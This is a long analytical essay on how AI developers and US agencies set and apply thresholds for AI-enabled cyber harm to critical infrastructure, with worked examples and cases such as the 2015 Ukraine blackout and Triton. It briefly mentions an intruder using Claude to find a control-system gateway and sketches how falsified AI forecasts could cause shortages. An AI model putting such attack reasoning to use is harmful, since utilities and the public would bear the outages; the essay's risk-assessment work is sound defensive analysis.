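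A threshold of $1 billion in losses from a "single incident" would miss harm that AI spreads across many smaller attacks. A model that helped criminals carry out 40 separate attacks, each costing $50 million, would contribute to $2 billion in losses without crossing the threshold. OpenAI associates its High level with this kind of harm, a larger volume of ordinary attacks. A limit on total harm over a stated period, such as a year, would cover it, but applying that limit would require working out which attacks the model had made possible.

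### What the wording leaves open

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, found that companies increasingly used similar factors in their thresholds, such as the attacker's skill and the use of zero-days, but did not agree on what the terms meant. Several thresholds depend on words like "meaningful", "material" and "significant" that the companies do not define. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores involve judgement and measure what companies wrote, not what they do. Still, the finding matters because a company that never states its tolerance can relax it without outsiders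 noticing.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold refers to "automating" attacks, whereas an AI might greatly speed up human attackers before it can automate anything. Readers could disagree about whether such a model meets the threshold, since it removes a bottleneck but automates nothing.

Thresholds can be worded more exactly. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not say why. Meta still uses a number in one of its scenarios, which covers flaws that would take a team of experts an average of a month or more to find.

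Many companies use AI that people can already obtain as the baseline for judging a new model, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this can make growing danger look like ordinary progress. Amazon's threshold, for example, counts only uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools", so it rises whenever public tools improve. Companies could instead fix the baseline for cyber attacks, as some have in other fields. OpenAI judges help with known biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic judges help with novel ones against a world with only the best models of 2023.

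A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it leaves out the tools attackers have gained since. If attackers can already download an equally useful model, withholding the new one will achieve little, even if both far exceed the tools of 2021. An assessor would do better to compare the new model with both the tools of a fixed year, to show how much the danger has grown, and current tools, to show what withholding it would change.

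Jackson and colleagues also object to yes-or-no cut-offs, which treat a model as dangerous just above the line and safe just below it. Risk managers in other fields work with probabilities. The criticism is right about the evidence but goes too far if it extends to the release decision, because a company must either release a model or not, and a limit on probability is also a cut-off. Companies can still state how confident they are about which side of the line a model falls on.

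Jackson and colleagues also argue that thresholds give too much weight to novel attacks. This objection is strongest against OpenAI's Critical level and Meta's threshold, which involves a fully patched corporate network. It is weaker against OpenAI's High level, which explicitly includes scaling up existing attacks. The Monterrey intruder used techniques that anyone could look up, and many utilities are far from fully patched. Jackson and colleagues recommend dividing each threshold into parts that assessors can monitor separately, such as an AI's skill at exploring a network, and linking those parts to several scenarios so that nobody has to guess in advance which attack will matter.

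### Good thresholds and margins of safety

In 2025, Raman and colleagues, including many of the same Berkeley researchers, argued against waiting until such problems were solved. They called for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety where data are limited. Part of their approach is to leave a margin of safety by acting before the estimate reaches the unacceptable level, in case the estimate is too low.

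The margin should scale with the likely error. Suppose a regulator will not accept more than a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of a week-long water outage, and believes its estimates could be too low by a factor of nine. It should then act once the estimate reaches one in 90,000. If the error could be a factor of 81, the trigger becomes one in 810,000. Wider margins also block more systems that are in fact safe, so a regulator that is less sure of its estimates will prohibit more useful tools.

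Margins on capability are harder to calculate. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a buffer of a sixfold increase in scale, so that its tests would give warning before a model became dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that existing techniques could not predict it with confidence. The company relied on rough predictions instead and thought the risk was minimal because models' abilities were improving smoothly at the time.

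OpenAI's governance framework says that, as a precaution, the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. The effect of this approach depends on how good the tests are. A weak test that finds nothing may give false reassurance. If the company recognises that a test is weak, it can rule out very little and will have to treat almost every new model as having crossed the threshold.

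### One threshold and two verdicts

Microsoft's High threshold covers meaningful uplift to attackers of low to medium skill in highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. In a hypothetical example, two assessors apply it to the same trial of 300 computing graduates who have never worked with industrial equipment. Each graduate has ten working days to stop treatment at a simulated water utility. The graduates are split into three groups of 100. In the group using only the tools available at the end of 2022, 6 succeed, compared with 12 in the group that also has AI models anyone can download today and 18 in the group with the new model. Each successful attack stops treatment for about 30 hours, and the utility's storage tanks hold a day's supply.

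The first assessor compares the new model with the tools of 2022 and finds that it triples the number of successes. She judges that increase meaningful and considers an attack that leaves a city without treated water highly disruptive, so she concludes that the model has crossed the threshold.

Her colleague compares it with what attackers can already download. The increase is 6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. He adds that the tanks would cover all but the last six hours, which he considers more a nuisance than a disaster. He concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold. Both of them have read the evidence correctly and carefully, and the threshold's wording supports both conclusions.

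A threshold that would make them agree has to fix the attacker, the time, the target, the harm and the baseline, and say what happens in case of doubt. It might read as follows:

*The model crosses the threshold unless a trial shows that it adds less than 10 percentage points to the share of computing graduates, without industrial experience, who can stop treatment at the reference utility for at least 24 hours within ten working days. The comparison is with graduates who use only tools available at the end of 2022. The trial shows this if the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase is below 10 points.*

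Both assessors now have to make the same calculation. The increase is 18 − 6 = 12 points. Its standard error, which measures how far chance alone is likely to shift the result, is

√(0.18 × 0.82/100 + 0.06 × 0.94/100) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 points

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points, on either side, so it runs from roughly 3 to 21 points. The upper end is above 10, and both assessors must conclude that the model has crossed the threshold.

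The rule also includes a margin of safety that shrinks as the evidence improves. If a model added nothing, and 6 of 100 graduates succeeded with it and 6 of another 100 succeeded without it, the upper end would be about 6.6 points and the company could release the model. If each group had only 20 graduates and one success, the upper end would be about 13.5 points. The same harmless model would then fail, giving the company a reason to pay for a larger trial.

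The 10 points, the graduates and the reference utility are all as arbitrary as the figures above, but people can argue about them before they know the result. The assessors could still agree on the wrong answer. If the simulated utility were better defended than most real ones, the trial could lead both of them to clear a model that makes attacks on ordinary utilities much easier.

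## Placing a system with a broad scenario

A threshold is useful only if an assessor can tell which systems might reach it. The US government had this problem with ordinary computers long before AI, and its first attempt to list the country's critical infrastructure went badly. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes how DHS began asking the states for nominations in 2004. The department's database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and listed petting zoos and water parks alongside nuclear power plants. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered subway stations separately. The department's inspector general found many entries of no obvious importance and no assurance that the critical assets were included.

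### The list of 2013

Section 9 of President Obama's *Executive Order 13636* (February 2013) gave DHS a narrower task. The department had 150 days to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident "could reasonably result in catastrophic regional or national effects" on the economy, national security, or public health and safety. It had to apply consistent criteria, consult the agencies responsible for each sector, and update the list every year. It also had to tell owners confidentially that their infrastructure was on the list and why.

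DHS described its criteria in a Federal Register notice, *Notice of Completion of Notification of Cyber-Dependent Infrastructure* (2014). Officials started from functions, the services that infrastructure provides, and asked whether a cyber incident could put each candidate out of action and, if so, whether the loss could be catastrophic for a region or the nation. They set "catastrophic" above the "debilitating" impact in the legal definition of critical infrastructure, so that only the worst cases would qualify.

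The account of how officials answered these questions comes from MITRE, whose analyst Chris Sledjeski had previously worked at DHS. Much of the work relied on broad working-definition scenarios. Some relied only on a general acknowledgement that a cyber attack could affect the function "in a conceivably scalable manner", which presumably means that the disruption could spread well beyond one site. Officials met the sector agencies in person to judge more quickly how much each sector depended on technology. The entities they chose generally used computers for their vital functions and had no practical alternative. A railway that used computers but could dispatch its trains by telephone for a week would not have fitted that description.

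DHS sent the first list to the president on 19 July 2013. The names are secret, but the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity obtained a redacted report through a freedom of information request. A working group had found 61 entities in five sectors that met the criterion. For 13 sectors, subsectors or modes of transport, it did not expect an incident at a single entity to have catastrophic effects. The Environmental Protection Agency said water was not on the list, although a security executive told Congress that water was one of four main targets for attacks with an immediate impact. The focus on single entities may explain the omission, because thousands of utilities supply American drinking water and few serve a whole region.

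Being on the list did not in itself impose new duties on owners. They could apply for faster security clearances, which might give them access to classified threat information, and might receive priority for technical assistance. Any owner, listed or not, could ask DHS to reconsider its decision. A mistaken listing therefore did a company little harm. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, urged DHS to publish parts of the secret assessment so that policymakers could debate its priorities, though he conceded that disclosure might frighten the public and inform adversaries.

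### What replaced the list

DHS kept updating the list annually, according to its *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk ("Section 9 Report") Summary* (2018). By April 2024 it held around 500 entities, according to a senior official cited in Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024). That is about eight times the first count. Without the names or the cut-off values, outsiders cannot tell whether the list grew because more companies had come to depend on computers or because officials had become less strict.

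That month President Biden signed a memorandum that required CISA to identify "systemically important entities", which are organisations that control infrastructure whose disruption could cause "nationally significant and cascading" harm. The law firm Freshfields notes that the new list also satisfies the 2013 order, and that the government will not publish it either. The new criterion explicitly covers harm that spreads from one organisation to others. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum left the agencies to choose how to identify the entities.

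Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, reports that by late 2026 CISA was working from a shorter list of about 100 companies, picked for a first round of talks. A government working group identified the companies that provide the most important functions, and CISA chose those that also appeared in five to six years of intelligence about what adversaries seemed to value, such as the places where they were gaining access in advance. Unlike the 2013 criteria, which covered only the potential consequences of an incident, this selection also uses evidence about the likelihood of an attack. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said that if a port matters, the agency also has to talk to its energy and telecommunications providers.

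Officials and companies used to make such judgements through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, whose legal framework let them confer in confidence. The 2013 order told DHS to consult the council, among others, but DHS terminated it in March 2025. Sixteen months later, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) reported that the department had proposed a replacement. Broad scenarios depend on this kind of consultation more than detailed models do, because much of the evidence for them comes from what an operator's engineers are willing to tell a regulator.

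### Five steps for an AI system

In October 2023, Sledjeski proposed in MITRE's paper that the government do for AI what it had done for computers ten years earlier. The results would inform decisions about whether to use AI for a given function at all and how much effort to spend on securing it. The paper describes a narrowing process and the kind of scenario to use, but it has no worked example. It also uses only cut-off points, so a system is either in or out. The table puts the paper's recommendations in order and adds an undecided verdict for harms close to the threshold.

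| Step | Question | Who is best placed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrow | Which vital functions in this sector depend on AI? | Sector agencies and operators |
| 2. Test for scale | Could a cyber attack on the AI disrupt the function widely? | AI security specialists, together with the engineers who run the service |
| 3. Bound the harm | How many people would lose the service, for how long, and at what cost? | Operators, emergency planners and economists |
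| 4. Compare | Is the harm far above the threshold, far below it, or close? | The assessor, by arithmetic |
| 5. Decide | In, out or undecided? | The official who has to answer for the decision |

The assessor starts with the sector agencies because they know roughly where AI is in use. In 2023, public information indicated some use in energy, health care, transport, finance, manufacturing and the defence industry. Within a sector, the assessor looks for functions that would stop without the AI. A power company, for example, might use one AI tool to write to customers and another to balance supply and demand. The assessor can exclude the first tool immediately, and can also exclude the second if control room staff are able to do the balancing themselves and have practised it recently enough for that claim to be credible.

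The assessor cannot simply reuse the 2013 list, because MITRE expected AI to bring into scope functions in health care, finance and manufacturing that had not previously met the government's threshold. CISA's set of 55 national critical functions is a better starting point. It covers activities across all sectors and does not assume that the important companies are the same as before.

The second step is to consider how a disruption could grow. RAND distinguishes cascading risk, in which one function's failure spreads to others, from common-cause failure, in which several functions fail together for the same reason. An attack on the balancing tool would cascade if the resulting blackout stopped the pumps at a water utility. The attack would produce a common-cause failure if 50 power companies used the tool and one flaw let an attacker disable it at all of them. MITRE saw this danger in widely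 used models.

The 2013 procedure would probably have missed that danger. The order barred DHS from listing commercial information technology products, and an AI model that hundreds of utilities buy looks very much like one. DHS's working group also considered the effects of an incident at a single entity, and each utility might have seemed unimportant on its own. CISA officials later described the same weakness in a separate federal list of critical assets. According to the Congressional Research Service, they told auditors that losing one asset might not meet the list's thresholds even if the combined effect of losing several was nationally significant.

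For AI, the assessor sometimes has to judge a shared component instead of a company. MITRE recommends this and suggests that security requirements might apply to the AI's hardware and software, the environment in which a developer produces it, or the services that connect to it. Danielle Jablanski's *Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Prioritization* (Atlantic Council, 2023) cites a proposed legal definition of systemically important infrastructure that includes the widespread compromise of technologies or services. Johnson's article *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) covers a report with a broader proposal, which is for the US to treat the AI industry itself as a critical sector, with CISA as its lead agency.

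In the third step, the assessor assumes the attack has succeeded and estimates the harm, without estimating how often that would happen. The estimate needs a realistic duration for the disruption, which depends on whether the attack damages equipment or only switches it off, and on how quickly staff can work without the AI. The last two steps are short if the harm is very large or very small.

### Three systems and a $10 billion threshold

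Suppose a regulator sets an illustrative threshold of $10 billion and has to place three AI systems that help to run electricity networks. It costs each lost day of service at $140 per person, a figure from a detailed scenario of an attack on the US power grid:

harm = people affected × days without service × $140

The regulator also assumes that any estimate could be three times too high or three times too low. It therefore excludes a system if three times the estimate is still below $10 billion, and includes it if a third of the estimate is still above $10 billion.

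| System | People and duration | Estimated harm | Range with a threefold error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool at one local utility | 200,000 for 1 day | $28 million | $9 million to $84 million | Out |
| Platform that many utilities share | 60 million for 7 days | $58.8 billion | $19.6 billion to $176 billion | In |
| Platform for one region | 25 million for 3 days | $10.5 billion | $3.5 billion to $31.5 billion | Undecided |

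The first two verdicts hold despite poor data for two reasons. The worst gaps in the records concern the number of attackers, their attempts and their chance of success, and the calculation uses none of these. The quantities it does use can be badly wrong without changing the verdicts. Both verdicts would be the same if the regulator doubled the cost per day, found that the shared platform serves only 40 million people, or moved its partly arbitrary threshold to $5 billion or $15 billion.

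However, the shared platform's place above the threshold is less secure than the local tool's place below it. The local tool would reach the threshold only if the true harm were 357 times the estimate, whereas the shared platform would fall below it if the estimate were six times too high. Operators generally know how many customers they have, so most of the doubt is about the length of the outage and the cost per day. If the estimates of both were three times too high, the harm would be $58.8 billion ÷ 9, or about $6.5 billion, which is below the threshold. A regulator who thought that combination realistic would have to call the shared platform undecided as well.

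The regional platform's estimate is only 5 per cent above the threshold, so a somewhat smaller margin of error would not settle whether to include it. The regulator needs facts that could change the estimate itself. If engineers show that staff could restore power by hand within 12 hours, the estimated harm falls to $1.75 billion. Even three times that is only $5.25 billion, which is below the threshold, so the platform is excluded. If they find that an attacker could use the platform to damage large transformers and cut the power for ten days, the estimate rises to $35 billion. A third of that is $11.7 billion, which is still above the threshold, so the platform is included. If the engineers cannot say, the regulator needs a rule for unresolved cases, and it should choose the rule before it knows which company the case concerns.

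All three verdicts cover only financial loss. Since 2009 the federal programme that lists critical assets has considered deaths, economic loss, the length of mass evacuations and effects on national security, with a threshold for each. An AI tool that controlled ventilators in a few hospitals would have a low estimated cost under the formula above but could still be unacceptable. The assessor has to repeat the comparison for each kind of harm and treat the system as in if any one kind is clearly over its threshold.

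Placing a system "in" also does not mean that the harm is likely. If an attack on the shared platform succeeded once in ten years on average, the expected loss would be about $5.9 billion a year. If it succeeded once in 10,000 years, the expected loss would be about $5.9 million a year. The system would be "in" either way, because the regulator assumed that the attack had already succeeded. A regulator who knew the expected loss would probably spend far more on the first risk than on the second, but the scenario does not provide that figure.

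### When the system is a model in an attacker's hands

MITRE's steps begin with a service, but an assessor judging what attackers could do with a model has to choose the targets. The assessor can still use the list of critical functions, but as a list of possible targets. Intelligence on adversaries, like the intelligence CISA used to select 100 companies, can narrow the list.

The second question also changes, from whether someone could corrupt the AI to whether the AI could help someone disrupt the function on a scale they could not otherwise reach. Answering it requires a baseline of what attackers can do without the AI, which the original method does not need, and knowledge that no single group has. The developer's testers know what the model can do, the utility's engineers know which safety systems an attacker would have to defeat, and intelligence agencies know which groups might try.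 A developer making the judgement alone has to guess at the safety systems and the likely attackers.

Bounding the harm is much less informative when the systems being assessed are models that attackers might use. Cutting power to 60 million people for a week would cost $58.8 billion whichever model the attacker had used, so a chatbot that can barely write a working program would receive the same figure as a model that finds unknown flaws in industrial controllers. In MITRE's version, the harm depends on how many people rely on each system, so calculating it does much to distinguish them. Placing an attacker's model depends almost entirely on the judgement about uplift.

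Small attacks by many users of the same model can also add up. One group that blacked out the local utility above would cause $28 million in harm. If the model enabled 125 groups to do this to utilities of the same size, the total would be $3.5 billion, and three times that is $10.5 billion. Attacks that are each clearly out would therefore be undecided when counted together. The assessor thus needs a rough estimate of how many groups would use the model in this way, which the original method does not require.

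The developer, or a government with power over releases, makes the final decision here, rather than the operator or its regulator. An undecided verdict calls for more caution because a developer cannot recall a model it has published for anyone to download, whereas a utility can remove a balancing tool it has misjudged. OpenAI took roughly this approach with Astra in August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out critical capabilities.

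### How much the test excludes

One objection is that almost any system could disrupt a service in a "conceivably scalable" way. For example, an attacker might corrupt the tool that writes to a power company's customers, use it to get into the billing system, move from there to the control room and cause a blackout. Each step is conceivable, but an assessor who accepts the whole chain would have to place the tool alongside the platform that balances the grid. The list would soon fill with minor entries, like the one that included petting zoos.

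Jablanski makes a related criticism of infrastructure planning in general, arguing that analysts often describe the loss of a function without a realistic account of the cyber attack that would cause it. Thousands of flaws in industrial equipment are publicly known, but a flaw does not automatically let an attacker control the process. She proposes a scoring method in which owners rank attack scenarios for a particular site, and governments use a standard score to compare, for example, a prison with a water utility. This would exclude many implausible chains, but it requires far more information, and according to the Atlantic Council paper itself, nobody has a good inventory of the industrial technology in use across the sectors. A regulator with several hundred AI tools to consider could not start with this method.

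Defenders of broad scenarios can reply that the method only sorts systems for closer study, so a false alarm takes some engineers' time and the closer study can correct it. The 2013 record partly supports them, since officials using such scenarios arrived at 61 entities, not 77,069. But the words "conceivably scalable" can't explain much of that result. The order's test was what an incident "could reasonably" cause, which is stricter. Officials also excluded entities that could manage without computers and those whose loss would not be catastrophic. These filters exclude the customer tool as well, because the company can write its own letters and no one would lose power.

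The reply is weaker for models that attackers might use. Neither filter works on them, because no service depends on the model and the harm comes from the attacker's choice of target. That leaves only the judgement about uplift, and if the assessor asks only whether uplift is conceivable, every capable model falls within the scenario. The assessor should at least have to name each step of the attack, say what would normally stop it, and explain how the model overcomes that obstacle. A panel of experts may still misjudge the explanation because of their biases, but other people can then see which step they disagree about.

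The defence also assumes that a system judged "in" will only be studied. DHS's list fitted this assumption well, because it mainly gave companies access to help. But if a regulator bans every system judged "in", or a developer withholds it, a false alarm deprives people of a useful tool. A broad scenario is too little evidence to justify either step.

Wrongly ruling a system out is harder to notice than wrongly ruling one in, because nobody studies a system that is out. Some "out" verdicts will also become wrong over time. If another 299 utilities of the same size bought the local tool, it would serve 60 million people, as many as the shared platform, with no change to its software. The 2013 order required a review every year, which may be too slow for AI tools that can spread through a sector in months. A regulator could instead make each "out" verdict conditional on a maximum number of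 customers. With the threefold margin, the local tool would stay out until it served about 24 million people if an outage could last one day, or about 3.4 million if it could last a week.

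## Attacks on availability, integrity and confidentiality

The $10 billion example covers the cost of a temporary power outage, which fits an attack on availability. In an attack on integrity, such as falsifying readings, the power may stay on while equipment overheats. If the attacker only copies files, which is an attack on confidentiality, service continues as before. An assessor therefore has to identify which of these properties an attack compromises before estimating how large the harm could be.

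The property also affects how long the harm lasts:

duration of harm = time until someone notices + time to stop the attack and restore the service

People notice a blackout almost immediately. Falsified data can go unnoticed for months, and the harm may grow during that time. A theft of information may be discovered before any physical harm has begun.

### Three attacks on infrastructure

On 23 December 2015, attackers struck three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within 30 minutes, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which relies on interviews with the companies' staff, describes the attackers operating the circuit breakers remotely. The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian state. SANS and the North American electricity industry's threat-sharing centre, E-ISAC, report that 30 substations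 at one company were disconnected for three hours and that staff had to switch to manual operation. Customers noticed the outage at once, but its extent took longer to establish. The first count, based on one company's figures, was about 80,000 customers.

This is one of the best-documented blackouts caused by a cyber attack, and it was small compared with the thresholds above. If each customer represents 2.5 people, and all of them lost power for three hours, the harm at $140 per person per day would be about $10 million, a thousandth of the illustrative $10 billion threshold. To reach that threshold, attackers would have had to hit many more companies or keep the power off for much longer. The Ukrainian staff limited the duration by working the equipment by hand. Two months later, all three companies were still operating under constraints.

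The 2017 attack on Petro Rabigh, a Saudi refinery and petrochemical complex, was an attack on integrity. It targeted a safety system that automatically shuts the process down when it detects dangerous conditions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute and others installed Triton, malicious software that would let the plant run unsafely "while appearing to be operating normally". Fortune (2022) reported that the refinery's work with sulphur could cause an explosion if not properly regulated.

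The software contained or caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice. Without the fault, the plant might not have discovered the attack until there was an accident. E&E News reports that after the first shutdown, in June, the manufacturer's specialists found nothing very unusual and the plant restarted. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* reports that the attackers remained unnoticed in the network until the second shutdown, in August.

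Disabling a safety system leads to injury only if a dangerous condition then arises, so the expected harm depends on how often such conditions occur. Suppose one arises every ten years on average, and the safety system fails to respond one time in a thousand. Accidents then occur at a rate of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a year, or one in ten thousand years. If an attacker secretly disables the system for a year, the chance of an accident in that year rises to nearly one in ten, even if the attacker does nothing else. An attacker who can also create a dangerous condition does not have to wait for one to arise.

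Triton affected one plant, but other plants use similar equipment. The Justice Department alleges that in 2018 the group researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into their owner's computers.

The campaign by Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, is mainly an attack on confidentiality. The US National Security Agency (NSA) lists communications, energy, transport, water and wastewater organisations among the targets. The group studies each organisation in detail and uses valid accounts, so its activity can pass for that of an employee. In some cases it kept its access for at least five years, according to CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. The agencies believe the group intends to use this access to attack operational technology (OT) in a crisis.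 When a utility discovers such an intruder, its measurable loss is the cost of an investigation and new passwords, but governments worry about the outages that the access would make possible, perhaps at many utilities on the same day.

### A forecasting tool that stops, misleads or leaks

The same properties apply to the other kind of risk, in which someone attacks an AI function that infrastructure relies on. Suppose a power company uses an AI tool to forecast the next day's demand, which will peak at 10,000 megawatts (MW). The tool is usually accurate to within 2 per cent. The company schedules enough generation to meet the forecast and keeps another 500 MW in reserve.

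If an attacker disables the tool, staff notice immediately and go back to an older statistical method that is accurate to within 4 per cent. They hold an extra 200 MW in reserve to cover the larger error. At $10 per MW per hour, that costs 200 × 24 × $10 = $48,000 a day, and nobody loses power.

This assumes that the older method still works and that someone remembers how to use it. The December 2025 guidance on AI in OT by CISA and its partners warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills needed when it fails. It tells operators to keep a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control, and advises them to ask suppliers whether a product can work without constant access to the supplier's cloud. If it cannot, an attack on that cloud could stop the tool for every customer at once.

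An attacker who makes the tool produce false forecasts can do more damage, but has to choose the error carefully. The reserve would cover an error of less than 500 MW, and staff would immediately query a forecast of 2,000 MW. They might believe a forecast of 9,200 MW, which would be plausible on a mild day. The company would then have 9,200 + 500 = 9,700 MW available, 300 MW short of the 10,000 MW peak. It would have to buy power from its neighbours or disconnect 3 per cent of demand.

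The company's best protection is an independent measurement. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses. In this scenario, actual demand would be well above the forecast by mid-morning, and the company could avoid the shortage if it could start another power station in time. However, if the neighbouring companies used the same tool and the same corrupted weather data, they would also be short of power and have none to sell.

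AI can also give plausible but false answers even when no attacker is involved, so the agencies conclude in their guidance that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. A company that cannot catch these errors is unlikely to catch ones that an attacker introduces on purpose. The agencies are also wary of AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators know about it. An attacker could also cause a monitoring tool to report faults that do not exist, which could lead staff to shut down healthy equipment. The loss of integrity would then cause a loss of availability.

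An attacker who copies the tool's data leaves the forecast unchanged, and the company may never find out. The guidance separates short-lived readings, such as voltages and temperatures, from engineering information, such as network diagrams and safety documents, which has "enduring value" to attackers. A company can replace a stolen password in minutes, but it would have to rebuild part of its network to make a stolen diagram useless. Even the readings can last longer than expected, because a model trained on them may retain them. Collecting operating data in one place to train AI also gives an attacker the information to plan a more precise physical effect. In the forecasting example, stolen records could reveal that the company keeps 500 MW in reserve, and the attacker would then know that the forecast error has to exceed that amount.

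### When a leak counts

MITRE prioritizes availability and integrity because it expects high-risk AI functions to rely heavily on both, particularly where software controls physical equipment. It counts a loss of confidentiality only if someone could use it "to generate catastrophic impacts on the economy or national security". It suggests that privacy laws and other rules will probably deal with other losses of confidentiality.

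This order suits a method for identifying extreme harm. If attackers steal five million customers' billing records from a water company, many people may suffer from fraud, but they still have water. Data breaches are also common, so listing them all would do little to help an official decide which AI functions could endanger a region.

The case for giving confidentiality more weight is that, in real attacks, a loss of confidentiality can come before an outage. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, a law firm's summary of the industry investigation, says that the attackers began studying the utility's systems about six months before the blackout. The companies also believed that the attackers had obtained legitimate login details in advance. If so, the blackout depended on an earlier loss of confidentiality, and the companies could still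 have prevented it at that stage by changing passwords. Volt Typhoon's activity looks like the same preparation over a longer period, though it has not led to a blackout so far.

MITRE's exception covers this case because it requires only that attackers could use the stolen network plans or credentials to cause a catastrophe. But MITRE doesn't specify how much of the later harm an assessor should attribute to the leak. Suppose stolen plans raise the chance that an attack on a grid succeeds from 2 to 6 per cent, and a successful attack would cost $20 billion. An assessor who attributes the whole $20 billion to the leak will place it above a $10 billion threshold. One who counts only the added risk gets 0.04 × $20 billion = $800 million per attempt, far below the threshold. The first approach would classify the theft of almost any network diagram as a potential catastrophe. The second requires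 probability estimates, which broad scenarios are meant to avoid.

A rougher test is to ask what the attacker would still have to do after the theft. An attacker who steals a diagram of the grid still has to get into the control room's systems, and may have been able to reconstruct much of the diagram from public sources. Stealing a control room login overcomes one of the main obstacles to an attack. The assessor can therefore treat the login theft as part of the attack it permits, and examine the diagram more closely before deciding whether to do the same with it.

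MITRE's exception is also worded too narrowly. It mentions the economy and national security but not public health or safety, although the legal definition of critical infrastructure includes both. Read literally, it would exclude stolen plans that helped someone poison a town's water, which MITRE is very unlikely to have intended. Privacy laws are a poor substitute for the exception because they protect personal information, which a substation's wiring diagram does not contain.

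MITRE was writing about attacks on AI functions. When the attackers themselves use AI, stolen information is probably more useful than it was in 2015, because a model can search thousands of files for the few that matter. In the Monterrey intrusion, Claude identified one server as a gateway to the control systems. An assessor who assumes that attackers still need months of study, as the Ukrainian attackers did, may therefore overestimate how much warning a utility will have.

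### Rating a system by its worst property

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, requires US federal agencies to rate the potential impact of losing availability, integrity and confidentiality for most of their systems. The impact is low if the effect would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. A loss that could kill someone is rated high. Infrastructure companies can choose to use the standard.

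One of the standard's examples is the control system of a power plant that supplies a large military installation. Managers find that disclosing the sensor readings would do no harm, but that losing their integrity or availability would have a high impact. The system also holds administrative records, which rate low on all three properties. The managers take the highest level for each property, which gives low for confidentiality and high for the other two. They then raise confidentiality to moderate because an intruder could also learn how the system works. The standard also requires agencies to protect password files and similar information as carefully as the most critical data on the system. It is therefore clearer than MITRE's paper on stolen credentials.

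FIPS 199 keeps the levels for availability, integrity and confidentiality separate. The single rating often associated with it comes from a companion standard, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200. Under its "high water mark" rule, the highest of the three levels applies to the whole system and determines its minimum protections. The table applies the rule to examples from FIPS 199, assuming that the police system holds only the records described.

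| System | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Single rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Police investigations | High | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Power plant control | Moderate | High | High | High |

The police system and the power plant receive the same rating for different reasons. Encrypting stored files would do a lot to protect the police system but little to keep the plant running, and manual controls would help only the plant. The rule also puts most systems' possible ratings in the top category, since 19 of the 27 combinations of three properties at three levels include at least one high. Within that category, the scale does not distinguish a system whose failure could kill one person from one whose failure could kill thousands, so a regulator cannot use it to identify which systems might exceed a threshold for catastrophe.

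CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), issued by the US government committee that sets rules for those systems, rejects the single rating. It keeps separate levels for confidentiality, integrity and availability so that agencies can choose protections more precisely. This solves the problem of the police and the power plant, but it does not address attacks in which several properties fail together.

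NIST used the single rating because a compromise of one property usually affects the others. The Ukrainian blackout supports this. The attackers stole login details, issued unauthorised commands, and then wiped computers. They also disabled communication equipment at substations and scheduled the backup power for some servers to switch off, which US investigators thought was meant to slow the recovery.

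If availability, integrity and confidentiality tend to fail together, the worst of their separate ratings can be much too low. Suppose that staff with working computers could have closed the breakers again in ten minutes, and that wiping the computers alone would not have cut anyone's power. Rated separately, the worse attack would cut power to 225,000 customers for ten minutes, a loss of 37,500 customer-hours. If the two together kept all those customers without power for three hours, the loss was 675,000 customer-hours, or 18 times as much. Picking the largest of the separate estimates cannot produce that figure, so the assessor has to write a further scenario in which the attacker disrupts the service and the means of restoring it at the same time.

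### Spread, control and response

In an August 2026 review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Thapa and colleagues make a broader objection. They accept that the three properties are still relevant but treat them as secondary, because the properties do not explain how a failure in one place becomes a failure of infrastructure. Their framework has five parts: the abilities AI gives to attackers and defenders, the routes a compromise takes in, its spread between systems, control over the outcome, and the capacity to respond.

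Their example is the grid assistant that gives unsafe advice. Classified by availability, integrity and confidentiality, this is a loss of integrity. An assessor could rate it high and stop there, without learning why one bad document might endanger the grid.

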